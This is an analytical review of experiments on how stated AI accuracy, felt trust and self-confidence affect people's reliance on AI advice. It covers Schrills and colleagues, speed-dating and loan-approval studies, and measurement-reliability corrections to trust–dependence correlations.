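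Correlations from a sample of this size are uncertain, so the next table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported correlations and the group sizes. At most 126 of the 149 participants gave trust scores, because the control group gave none. An interval based on all 149 would therefore be too narrow for trust, but it shows the most precision the full sample could have provided.

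| Correlation with agreement | Reported value | Interval from those who answered | Interval if all 149 had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, single question | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.64 (56 people) | 0.31 to 0.57 |
| Trust, long questionnaire | 0.42 | 0.21 to 0.60 (70 people) | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| Believed reliability | 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.50 (149 people) | 0.22 to 0.50 |

Pooling the two trust measures gives a correlation with agreement of about 0.43, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.57. Trust therefore accounted for around 19% of the differences in agreement between participants, and plausibly anywhere from 8% to 32%, which is not negligible. The researchers end their manuscript by pointing to the greater influence of "perceived system reliability", but participants' own estimates of the AI's reliability correlated slightly less with agreement than either trust measure did.

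According to the discussion section, the single question did not correlate significantly with dependence, which contradicts the reported 0.45. The section also states that the single question and the long questionnaire were not significantly correlated, although the design assigned them to different people.

The stronger claim, that trust adds nothing once one knows the stated reliability, comes from a regression that predicted each participant's agreement from trust and believed reliability. Together they explained less than 1% of the variation, which is puzzling because trust correlated with agreement at above 0.4. This is probably because the researchers fixed the regression's intercept at 80% to represent the stated reliability.

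An intercept is the value the line predicts when the other variables are zero. Trust scores ran from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.9, and average kappa among the people with trust scores was 78.5%. If the model used these raw scores, the line had to start at 80% for a trust score of zero and pass close to 78.5% at a score of 3.9. That line would be almost flat even if trusting people followed the AI far more than distrustful ones. Without the constraint, a line that fits the reported correlations would start at about 42% and rise by about 9 percentage points for each point of trust. The fixed intercept therefore seems to be why the regression showed no role for trust. When the researchers later fitted a different model, which accounted for repeated measurements of the same person, trust did predict agreement (*p* < 0.001), despite the random scores in the control group.

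The correlation of 0.43 also doesn't establish that felt trust determines how much people depend on the AI. Because the AI was always right in the test blocks, participants who were good at the puzzles often agreed with it, whether or not they used its advice. They may also have come to trust it because it kept confirming their answers, particularly if they rated their trust after block 1. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect skill.

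### One statement for everyone

The researchers told all 149 participants that the AI was right 80% of the time. Because the stated reliability never varied, it could not correlate with anything, and the experiment could not test whether changing it would change behaviour. Average agreement was close to 80%, but that does not show that the stated figure caused it. Much lower agreement in a group told 60%, with everything else the same, would be stronger evidence.

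Comparing this match with the trust correlation is also misleading, because the match concerns the average level of agreement, while the correlation concerns differences between people. Suppose everyone reads "80%", and the most trusting participants agree with the AI 95% of the time and the least trusting 65%. Average agreement might well be 80%, yet trust would predict very accurately who depends on the AI more. The stated 80% could not explain why some participants follow the AI more than others, because they all read the same figure.

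Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a pre-study in which they told 30 people that the AI was 90% reliable, although it was again always right. These participants solved 62% of the puzzles alone and close to 90% with the AI, so they too ended up near the figure they had read. This is the most suggestive evidence in the manuscript that the statement had an effect, but it compares two small studies without random assignment between them, and the pre-study was longer. The researchers lowered the figure to 80% for the main experiment, hoping participants would notice the gap between the statement and the AI's real performance.

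### Other ways to reach 80%

Participants could have agreed with the AI largely because they solved the puzzles themselves. In the baseline stage, without advice, their average kappa was 62%, which corresponds to about 70% correct answers. The AI was always right, so they would have agreed with it on those puzzles anyway. Advice raised agreement to about 83%, a gain of about 13 out of a possible 30 percentage points. By this estimate, participants took the AI's advice on only about 42% of the puzzles they would otherwise have got wrong. The same calculation gives about 74% for the pre-study.

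Even 42% may be too high, because people probably improved with practice. If they could solve 80% of the puzzles alone by the time they reached the test blocks, the share would fall to around one in eight. But some may have stopped trying and copied the AI, which would make their dependence higher than calculated. The researchers acknowledge that they can't easily tell who was giving up. Average completion times fell from 245 seconds at baseline to about 209 in block 1 and 154 in block 2 (apparently for each set of ten puzzles), but this could be because people became more skilled or because they checked the advice less. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't separate these explanations by measuring how often people switched to the AI's answer.

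It is less likely that most participants had discovered that the AI was always right, because anyone who knew this should have followed it every time. At the end of the experiment, participants estimated on average that it had been right 73% of the time, and only 48 of the 149 gave an estimate above 80%. Some may have partly noticed its true accuracy, which would help explain why agreement rose in block 2, but practice would explain the rise equally well.

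During familiarisation, participants saw the rule and judged the AI's advice on 20 puzzles, of which the AI got 16 right. So they had been told to expect 80% reliability and had also seen it for themselves. The 20 examples might have produced the same behaviour without the statement. The design cannot separate the effects of stated and observed reliability, because the researchers deliberately made the two equal.

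The researchers favour probability matching. They suggest that participants took the 80% to apply to the puzzles in front of them and rejected some recommendations accordingly. After a run of correct advice, a participant might have thought a mistake was due and looked for one, as a gambler expects red after a run of black. This is plausible for some people, but agreement rates varied too much for everyone to have done it. If each participant had independently followed the AI on 80% of 50 puzzles, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points in their agreement rates. The actual figure was about 14.5 points. Differences between participants accounted for around 71% of the variance in agreement, so some people consistently followed the AI more than others across the two blocks. The average of 83% combined people who nearly always agreed with the AI and people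 who agreed much less.

The bonus may have added to the rejections. A participant who believed the stated reliability of 80% could expect to score about 80% by always following the AI, but needed more than 90% to earn the extra £2. If the AI had been 80% reliable, always following it would have given her less than a 2% chance of reaching that score on the 50 supported puzzles. It therefore made sense for her to look for the AI's mistakes, even at the risk of rejecting some good advice. Such rejections would be a sensible response to the stated reliability and the bonus together, rather than the result of poor strategy, as in the probability-matching account.

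Finally, participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. Someone who reads that an AI is right 80% of the time, in an experiment about using its advice, may infer that she should reject a fifth of it. The researchers raise a related worry about participants' final estimates of the AI's accuracy. People on Prolific are used to attention checks, and some may have repeated the 80% to avoid losing their payment. Many did not, since the estimates averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 20 points, but the researchers could not identify those who did. Participants' real beliefs about the AI may therefore have correlated with their behaviour more strongly than the reported 0.37.

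### How far the researchers take it

Schrills and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that their results "question the conceptualisation of trust as a general predictor for dependence", especially in comparison with instructed reliability. In the manuscript, they call instructed reliability the strongest predictor of behaviour in their experiment. The figures don't support the comparison or the word "predictor", because the experiment used only one level of instructed reliability. They do support a narrower conclusion, that most of the variation in agreement came from sources other than measured trust and that the average participant rejected some correct advice from an AI described as fallible.

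In the discussion, the researchers limit their suggestion about instructed reliability to tasks in which the AI recommends a specific answer and people see it before they decide. They think trust may matter more when people have to act first, or when they must interpret information from the system themselves. They also note that the puzzles were abstract and difficult, that the participants had no expertise to contribute, and that the experiment may have been too short to show how dependence changes with experience.

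The experiment's most awkward limitation is that many participants may have had nothing to lose, and trust in Lee and See's sense requires that they do. Participants solved well under 90% of the puzzles on their own, and the researchers concede that many may have thought the bonus out of reach even with the AI's help. These participants would have received their £3.50 whether the advice was good or bad.

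## Do people follow a stated reliability when experimenters vary it?

To learn whether a stated reliability changes behaviour, researchers have to give different people different figures for the same AI. Schrills and colleagues (2025) used only one figure, but Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied it among almost 2,000 people in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They found that higher figures make people follow an AI more, but by much less than the figures rise.

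### Five groups, identical predictions

The participants, American workers on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, predicted the outcomes of real speed dates. They read one person's profile, including that person's ratings of his or her date, and predicted whether the person wanted to see the date again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer. Because everyone answered before seeing the model's prediction, the researchers could calculate both agreement rates and switch rates.

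In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged the same 40 speed dates and saw the same model prediction for each one. One group received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and they saw the figure again with every prediction. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that achieved those scores on 500 other speed daters but gave identical answers for the 40 dates.

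After 20 dates, a feedback screen showed participants how often their own first answers and the model's had been right. The model's figure was always 80%. They never learned the outcome of any single date. At the end, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model in each half.

The next table gives *η²* (eta squared), the share of the variation between participants that the stated figure accounts for. All six effects were statistically significant.

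| Outcome | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch rate | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Trust rating | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50. The bonus made no detectable difference to how much they followed or trusted the model.

The 3.6% and the 19% of variation in agreement that went with trust in the Schrills experiment measure different things, so comparing them does not show that trust matters more. Yin and colleagues assigned the reliability figures at random, so the 3.6% is an effect of the stated reliability, whereas the 19% is only a correlation. The 3.6% also depends on which reliability figures the researchers chose, and a wider range would probably have produced a larger share.

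### How closely does dependence follow the figure?

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who read 60%, 70% or no figure. The agreement rate was about 80% in the first group and 75% in the second, with almost no significant differences within either group. If people had matched their agreement to the stated reliability, as Schrills and colleagues suggest participants in their own study did, it would have risen from 60% to 95%.

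Part of the reason is that people often reach the same answer as the model without its help. According to He and colleagues, participants who saw no reliability figure switched to the model's answer in about 30% of initial disagreements. Since they ended at 75% agreement, they must have started at about 64%. Reaching 80% from the same starting point requires a switch rate of about 44%, so the higher reliability figures seem to have raised switching by about 14 percentage points. These numbers are rough because they come from rounded averages.

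For comparison, take an invented participant who believes whatever figure she reads and uses it as well as possible. Her self-confidence is calibrated, and she is equally often 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% sure of her first answer. She overrides the model only when she is surer of her answer than the stated figure. If the model is actually right 80% of the time, as it was here, she will disagree with it at first on 35% of the dates. The stated figure then affects her as follows:

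| Stated reliability | Overrides when at least | Switch rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% sure | 27% | 74% |
| 70% | 75% sure | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% sure | 87% | 95% |

The hypothetical participant's agreement with the model isn't proportional to its stated reliability either, since raising that figure from 60% to 90% affects only the dates on which she is between 60% and 90% sure. But her agreement rises by 21 percentage points, while the real participants' agreement rose by about 5. They behaved much as she would at 60%, but followed the model far less than she would at 90%.

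### How much of the figure do people believe?

One explanation is that people discount the stated reliability. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) measured how reliable people believed the model was, in a later experiment with 1,224 people and the same speed-dating task. After each final answer, participants gave the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model's prediction was right, and the researchers averaged these probabilities.

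The stated reliability was either 60% or 90%. Each prediction also came with an AI confidence score, between 0.5 and 0.8 for some participants and between 0.8 and 1 for others. After 20 dates, a feedback screen showed the model's accuracy so far, either 55% or 95%. Combining these three factors produced eight groups.

Before the feedback, in the groups whose model was performing at 55%, raising the stated figure from 60% to 90% had the following effects:

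| Outcome | Increase | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Believed reliability | 2.7 points | 0.26 |
| Agreement rate | 2.9 points | 0.17 |
| Switch rate | 5.5 points | 0.17 |
| Trust rating | 7.7% | 0.37 |

Raising the stated reliability by 30 percentage points thus raised believed reliability by less than 3 points, or about 9% of the difference. If people's beliefs change that little, the small change in their behaviour is not surprising. The effect on belief may be larger in other settings, because these participants were judging individual predictions and could see a profile and a confidence score, both of which gave them reasons to move away from the general figure.

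The confidence scores changed belief much more. In the same groups, high scores raised believed reliability by 7.2 points (0.72 standard deviations) but had no detectable effect on trust ratings. Their effects on agreement (0.12 standard deviations) and switching (0.15) were small, and both intervals included zero. High scores also tended to raise belief more when the stated reliability was 90%, so participants seem to have given more weight to the confidence score for a date when they were told the model was generally reliable.

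### After people see a record

The first experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that stated accuracy loses most of its effect once people have seen how the AI performs. But every participant received feedback, so the effect could have faded because they had stopped noticing a sentence they had read 20 times. The second experiment makes this unlikely. It gave each of 757 people a stated accuracy of either 60% or 90%, and a model that had been right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates.

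The published significance levels allow a rough estimate of how much more often people switched if they had read 90% instead of 60%, assuming groups of equal size:

| Model's accuracy on the feedback screen | Difference before feedback | Difference after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.35 standard deviations | 0.07 (not significant) |
| 100% | 0.54 standard deviations | 0.49 standard deviations |

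The effect of the stated reliability faded only in the row where the model had done badly. If people had just stopped noticing the statement, its effect should have faded in both rows. Rechkemmer and Yin found the same pattern with feedback of 55% and 95%: after the feedback, a higher stated reliability led to more switching and higher trust only if the model had performed well.

In a third experiment, Yin and colleagues gave 1,042 people a stated accuracy of either 50% or 90%, and feedback showing an accuracy of 55%, 80% or 100%. This time the stated accuracy still affected how much people followed the model after they had seen it score only 55%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough to leave a detectable effect, whereas the gap between 60% and 90% was not. This is plausible, because the second experiment had fewer than 200 people in each group and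 could have missed a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants may also have read "50%", but not "60%", as meaning that the advice was worthless, since a model that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers.

In both papers, "observed accuracy" was a number on a screen summarising the model's performance on 20 dates. Participants were not shown whether the model was right about each date. The experiments therefore compare the effects of two reported figures, one for a large set of other people and one for the cases the participant had just judged. The figure for the participant's own cases had more influence. In the experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, raising that figure from 55% to 95% increased later switching by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for raising the figure for other people from 60% to 90%.

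A large response to such a short record was often justified in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, although they worry that people rely on it too heavily. If a model is right 90% of the time on dates like these, the chance that it gets 11 or fewer out of 20 right is about 1 in 17,000. Anyone who reads "90%" and then sees 55% has good reason to conclude that the 90% figure does not apply to these dates.

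Participants who had read "60%" still followed the model less than those who had read "90%", even after seeing it get 20 out of 20 right. This is harder to justify. A model that is right 60% of the time has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of a perfect score, so they should have dropped the lower figure and behaved much like the other group. A discouraging statement can apparently keep influencing people despite evidence against it as strong as the evidence that led people to abandon an encouraging one.

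Feedback also let people compare the model's score with their own. In the first experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. After the feedback screen showed them both scores, agreement with the model rose in all ten groups, even among people who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and now learned that it had scored only 80%. If they had compared only those two figures for the model, they should have followed it less.

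To separate these comparisons, Yin and colleagues looked at 176 people who had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below the 80% it scored on the feedback screen. On average, these people also followed the model more afterwards, which suggests that they compared their own score with the model's recent one. However, people who had read 90%, saw the model score 55% and had done even worse themselves did not clearly follow it more, perhaps because it had fallen so far short of its stated accuracy. Since everyone received the feedback, some of the general rise may also have come from tiredness or habit. In the Schrills experiment, agreement rose from one block to the next without any feedback screen.

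### Does the figure work through trust?

In all these experiments, trust ratings usually rose when the statement made people follow the model more. The trust picture and the belief picture both predict this, so only a case where the outcomes come apart can distinguish them. Rechkemmer and Yin provide the best opportunity, because they changed three kinds of information and recorded four outcomes. The effects after the feedback screen, in standard deviations, were:

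| Change | Believed reliability | Agreement | Switching | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reliability, 60% to 90% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Feedback, 55% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| AI confidence scores, low to high | 0.56 | None detected | None detected | None detected |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the view that people's beliefs about a model's accuracy determine how often they follow it. Confidence scores changed what people said about the model's accuracy more than either of the other two changes, but people followed it no more often. Trust ratings match the behaviour better, because they rose sharply with the feedback but not detectably with the confidence scores.

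There are at least two ways to defend the belief picture. First, Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have used the displayed score as an anchor. They had just read a number between 0 and 1 for the model's chance of being right, and then had to estimate that chance on the same scale. Their answers may have moved towards the score without any real change in their beliefs.

The other defence, which Rechkemmer and Yin also raise, is that people may switch to the AI's answer only when their belief that it is right passes some threshold. With two possible answers, the sensible threshold is 50%. Suppose the inspector in the factory has labelled a part "sound" and the AI labels it "defective". A higher confidence score could change her belief without changing her verdict. If it raises her estimate that the AI is right from 65% to 72%, she should accept the AI's label at either estimate.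 If it raises her estimate from 30% to 37%, she should reject the label at either estimate.

The close match between trust and switching is also weaker evidence than it seems, because participants rated their trust only after they had finished and may have been describing what they had done. The feedback may also have affected their ratings for the first half, which they gave after seeing it.

The top row does not establish the direct picture either. The stated figure affected switching, while its effect on trust was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But the intervals are −0.01 to 0.21 for trust and 0.08 to 0.31 for switching, so the two effects could easily be the same size. Believed reliability also rose, so there is no sign here that people followed a number they didn't believe.

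### A figure that changed nothing

He et al. compared stating a reliability of 75% with stating none. In their main experiment, 281 people recruited through Prolific decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Of the participants, 87 saw only the recommendation, 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate, and 102 read that figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid, a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains. Everyone earned an extra 10 pence for each correct decision.

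The statement had no significant effect on agreement, switching, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance or any of the four trust scales. Overall, participants agreed with the AI in about 70% of cases, close to the stated 75%, but people who had never seen that figure did not agree with the AI detectably less often. The match between agreement and stated reliability in the Schrills experiment may also be a coincidence.

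This result doesn't contradict the speed-dating experiments, where figures of 60% and 70% also made no detectable difference compared with giving no figure. The loan experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. He and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences that would account for about 6% of the variation. Yin and colleagues' whole range of figures accounted for about that much of the variation in switching. Rechkemmer and Yin found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations for agreement, which a simple comparison of 87 people with 92 would detect only about one time in five.

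He and colleagues suspected that people follow accurate systems too little because they don't understand what an accuracy percentage means, and hoped that analogies would help. The analogies did not improve reliance on any measure, and there is little evidence that they improved understanding. Participants who saw an analogy did not report better understanding than the others, although within that group, those familiar with the analogy's subject said that they understood the system better. In written comments, 32 participants were positive about the analogies and 57 were negative. Fourteen of the critics said that the percentage had been clear enough without an analogy.

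The analogies may even have made decisions worse. People who saw them made the right final decision in 48% of cases, compared with 55% of those who saw the percentage alone and 54% of those who saw neither. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made the AI's fallibility more vivid, so people were more willing to stick with their own answers. But the analogy group did not follow the AI significantly less, so this explanation goes beyond the data. An analogy's effectiveness also depends on what people believe about the thing it refers to. One participant thought weather forecasts were wrong most of the time, and found it ironic to use one to illustrate 75% accuracy.

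A follow-up experiment gave 248 people all three analogies in turn. Their average familiarity ranged from 1.7 out of 6 for French trains to 5.1 for weather forecasts, but their reliance on the AI did not differ significantly between the analogies. Nobody made decisions without an analogy, so the follow-up can't show whether having one is better than having none.

People in the main experiment averaged 52% accuracy. They would have done much better by following the AI, which was right about seven of the ten applications. He and colleagues think that participants probably overestimated their own ability, in which case explaining the AI's accuracy would not solve the problem. This is a conjecture, because they did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing.

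The choice of applications may have contributed. In a pilot study without AI advice, people were right 43% of the time, which is worse than chance, and only 20% of the time on the applications the researchers had classed as difficult. Such applications mislead people, so someone whose confidence would be reasonable for ordinary loan applications would be badly overconfident on these.

### Better or worse than expected

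A stated figure can tell people something new only if it differs from what they already assumed. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, examined this with a task that the AI sometimes did very badly. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants read five transcripts, picked the honest contestant in each, and then saw an AI's choices one at a time. Each time, they could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's.

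GPT-4, a language model, gave answers for 132 transcripts, and about 56% of those answers were correct. The researchers selected from the right and wrong answers to create AI advisers that were right in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases. Some participants learned how accurate their adviser was, and others did not.

A person who has no idea which of the three contestants is honest has a 33% chance of picking correctly at random. If the AI is right 20% of the time, she should avoid its choice, because the other two contestants each have a 40% chance of being honest on average. If the AI is right 40% of the time, following it is slightly better than guessing. If it is right 60% of the time, its choice is, on average, three times as likely to be honest as either of the others.

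When people weren't told how reliable the 20% adviser was, using it made them significantly worse at detecting the truth than they had been on their own. Disclosure reduced their reliance on it and prevented this drop in accuracy. Disclosure also reduced reliance on the 40% adviser. People's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones when they knew the figure, and slightly but not significantly less accurate when they didn't. The 60% adviser made people more accurate, and they relied on it about equally whether or not they knew how good it was.

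Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be. The two weaker advisers fell short of these expectations and the best one met them, which would explain why disclosure changed behaviour only for the weaker two. This explanation is convincing, but the researchers measured expectations rather than assigning them at random, so people who expect a lot from an AI may also differ in other ways that affect how they use it.

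Each adviser also came with its own set of transcripts, and participants given the 20% adviser's set did worse than chance even before seeing any advice. Comparisons between advisers therefore reflect both the quality of the advice and the difficulty of the transcripts. The comparison between people who did and did not know an adviser's accuracy avoids this problem, because both groups read the same transcripts.

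The account based on expectations also fits the loan experiment if people assume that an AI that recommends loan decisions is right about three times in four. It fits the speed-dating experiments if people expected an accuracy of around 60% or 70%, so that only 90% and 95% surprised them. But neither group of researchers asked people what they expected before showing them a figure. Without that information, any lack of an effect can be explained by supposing that the stated figure matched expectations. If people had expected 80% or more from the speed-dating model, for example, the lack of a drop in the 60% group would count against the account.

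### Numbers and warnings

These experiments all stated reliability as a percentage, but much of what real users read about an AI's reliability is vaguer. In an experiment at the University of California, Merced, people who had been warned of an AI's limits still reversed about two-thirds of the decisions it contested, although its advice was random. Speed-dating participants who had read that their model was at least 90% accurate had a lower switch rate, about 44%, but the tasks were very different, so the comparison doesn't show that warnings are weaker than percentages. People might also have reversed even more decisions without the warning, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show that it failed.

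There is still reason to expect a general warning to have less effect than a specific figure. Someone who reads a stated reliability of 60% can compare it with her confidence in her own answer. The warning "This system can make mistakes" doesn't allow that comparison, because it is true both of a system that is right 99% of the time and of one that answers at random. Most people also already assume it, so reading it should barely change what they expect.

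These results suggest that changing the figure on the factory's screen from 80% to 95% would have a modest effect. In the speed-dating experiments, raising the stated figure by 30 points increased agreement by about 3 to 5 points. Raising it by half as much might therefore lead inspectors to agree with 1 or 2 more verdicts in every 100, although the relation is not linear and nobody has directly compared 80% with 95%. The effect should be larger if the inspectors had expected the system to be mediocre, and smaller if they had already assumed that it was nearly always right. Most of the effect would probably disappear if they then received a report showing that the system had been right about only 11 of the last 20 parts, but it would probably persist if the report showed 20 out of 20.

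## How well do felt trust and self-confidence predict dependence?

Inspectors who read the same figure on the screen can still differ widely in how often they follow the AI. This may be because some trust it more than others, or because some are surer of themselves. In most experiments that measure both trust and dependence, people who report more trust depend on the AI more. But the relationship is modest, and it is hard to tell how much of it comes from trust itself.

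### More trust, somewhat more dependence

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people on Prolific to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read the records of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, with the help of an AI that was right about 11 of them. Roughly half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. After the last case, everyone completed a trust questionnaire. Trust scores had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate. The switch rate covers only cases where participants first disagreed with the AI, so the link with trust can't come only from people who happened to think like the AI.

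The result was similar among experts. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists in Germany. The dermatologists placed each lesion on a scale from benign to malignant, saw where the AI placed it, and could then move their own answer. Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice (a correlation of 0.24). Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about 5 percentage points more movement, which is large relative to the average movement of about a tenth of the way.

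Küper and colleagues also report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 21% in relative self-reliance (RSR), but these percentages don't match their F statistics. With a single predictor and a sample of this size, the share of variation explained is F ÷ (F + 221). The reported F values of 13.9 and 10.2 give only 5.9% and 4.4%. The square roots of those shares are 0.24 and 0.21, so the reported percentages seem to be correlations mislabeled as shares of variation.

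Dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, so they accepted more of its good advice and more of its bad advice. Their trust predicted how much they followed the AI, but there is no sign that it helped them choose when to follow it.

All these dermatologists had read that the AI was 80% accurate, which was true. Yet their final answers matched the AI's in at most 67% of cases, compared with at most 64% before they saw its advice. They were right on 65% of the images and would have been right on 79% if they had always followed the AI. The close match between agreement and stated reliability in the Schrills experiment therefore does not extend to professionals with opinions of their own.

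The highest correlation with dependence in a large sample comes from Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, and participants could read the documents behind its verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Trust correlated at 0.425 with how often they used the AI's verdicts, accounting for 18% of the variation.

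There are two reasons for caution about this figure. First, Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and use of the AI in all three experimental groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall correlation could then be positive only if the groups differed greatly, with the more trusting groups using the AI much more. But the groups did not differ detectably in trust or use, so at least some of these figures must be wrong. Second, the questionnaire measured both people's beliefs about the system and their intention to rely on it. Intending to use the AI is so close to deciding to use it that a correlation between the two is weak evidence about trust as a feeling.

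### Alarms and expertise

Two experiments with alarm systems measured compliance with alarms separately from reliance on the system's silence. In the first (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*), 80 students in Tel Aviv sorted products into sound and faulty ones. Half used a system that was right 90% of the time, and half used one that was right 70% of the time. After 80 practice trials, and before the 200 that counted, the students answered one question about how much they trusted the system. Trust correlated with reliance at 0.31 but had no detectable correlation with compliance.

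Much of the 0.31 correlation probably comes from combining the two systems. Students who had practised with the better system trusted it more and relied on it more. The group averages and standard deviations imply that this difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.25, even if trust and reliance were unrelated among students using the same system. The remaining correlation would be less than 0.1, with an interval that includes zero.

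Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared certified airport screeners with students who had never screened baggage. Both groups looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, and half of the participants could use an automatic aid. Trust correlated with compliance at 0.56 among the students and −0.06 among the screeners. It had practically no correlation with reliance in either group.

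These correlations come from 15 novices and 12 screeners, and a difference this large between such small groups would arise by chance about one time in eight. Trust may still matter more to novices, who can't easily check an alarm for themselves.

The screeners complied with 76% of alarms, which Chavaillaz and colleagues note is almost equal to the alarms' 75% reliability. They suggest that experts are better at estimating how good the aid is. A simpler possibility is that the screeners recognised most of the weapons themselves, so they confirmed the correct alarms and rejected the false ones. The screeners had read only that the aid might sometimes fail, so people can end up matching an AI's reliability without having read a figure for it.

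The intervals in the next table are calculated from each study's correlation and number of participants, except the interval for the study by Spillner and colleagues.

| Study | People | Task | Trust measure | When they rated trust | Correlation with dependence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | 298 online participants | Predicting whether students graduate | Shortened questionnaire | After the task | Agreement 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35); switching 0.25 (0.09 to 0.39) |
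| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Classifying skin lesions | Five items | After the task | Weight of advice 0.24 (0.11 to 0.36) |
| Warren and colleagues | 208 online participants | Checking factual claims | Questionnaire on beliefs and intentions | After the task | Use of the AI's verdict 0.43 (0.31 to 0.53) |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | 80 students | Sorting products | One question | After practice, before the main task | Reliance 0.31 (0.10 to 0.50); compliance not significant |
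| Chavaillaz and colleagues | 15 novices | Screening baggage | Twelve items | After the task | Compliance 0.56 (0.07 to 0.83); reliance 0.00 |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | 12 certified screeners | Screening baggage | Twelve items | After the task | Compliance −0.06 (−0.61 to 0.53); reliance 0.01 |

The correlation of about 0.43 in the Schrills experiment is at the upper end of those in the larger studies. Even a correlation that high is not very useful to a factory that wants to identify its most dependent inspectors with a survey. If both measures are normally distributed, an inspector with above-average trust has a 58% chance of above-average dependence when the correlation is 0.25, and a 64% chance when it is 0.43, compared with 50% by chance.

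### What the questionnaires measure

The trust scores in these studies did not all measure the same thing. One of Küper and colleagues' items was "I believe in the system". The questionnaire in the baggage study includes "The system is reliable", and the one Spillner and colleagues shortened has sections on perceived reliability and technical competence. Scores that mix trust with believed reliability could correlate with dependence simply because people follow systems they believe to be accurate.

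The baggage study used the same questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury as the Schrills experiment. Its total score combines trust and distrust, which can mislead if they are distinct attitudes, as Scharowski and Perrig argue. An inspector with no strong feelings about the AI could get the same middling total as one who admires its accuracy but suspects that her employer uses it to monitor her. The two could behave quite differently. If distrust affects dependence more than trust does, or in different situations, the total score will not show it.

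A single question such as "How much do you trust the system?" avoids combining different attitudes into one score, but each person has to decide what "trust" means. The result is also more affected by chance, because there are no other answers to offset a careless one.

### Why a real link can look weak

A low correlation doesn't prove that trust has little to do with dependence, since chance variation in either measure will lower it. Psychologists call a measure *reliable* if it gives consistent results. This has nothing to do with how often an AI is right, so the term here will be *measurement reliability*. It is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, and it runs from 0 to 1. Its effect on a correlation, called *attenuation*, is:

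observed correlation = true correlation × √(measurement reliability of trust × measurement reliability of dependence)

If the true correlation between trust and dependence is 0.50, and the measurement reliabilities are 0.9 for trust and 0.5 for dependence, researchers will on average observe a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.34. Trust would then seem to explain 11% of the variation in dependence instead of 25%.

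A measurement reliability of 0.9 is realistic for a good questionnaire, and Küper and colleagues report about that for theirs. Measures of behaviour are often much noisier because they are based on a small number of decisions. In Spillner and colleagues' study, agreement rates had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If every participant had had the same 73% chance of agreeing with the AI on each of the 15 cases, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 11.4 points. On that assumption, more than 80% of the variance in agreement was noise. The real share was probably lower, because chance produces less variation when nearly everyone agrees with the AI on some cases and nearly everyone disagrees with it on others. Even so, a reliability of only 0.3 for agreement rates would not be surprising.

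If reliability was 0.3 for the behavioural measure and 0.9 for the questionnaire, the observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.48. The same correction makes much less difference to the Schrills experiment, where participants solved 50 puzzles with the AI's help and differed much more in how often they agreed with it. Measurement reliability there was probably above 0.8, so the correlation would rise only from 0.43 to about 0.5. The true correlations in the two studies may therefore be closer than the published ones.

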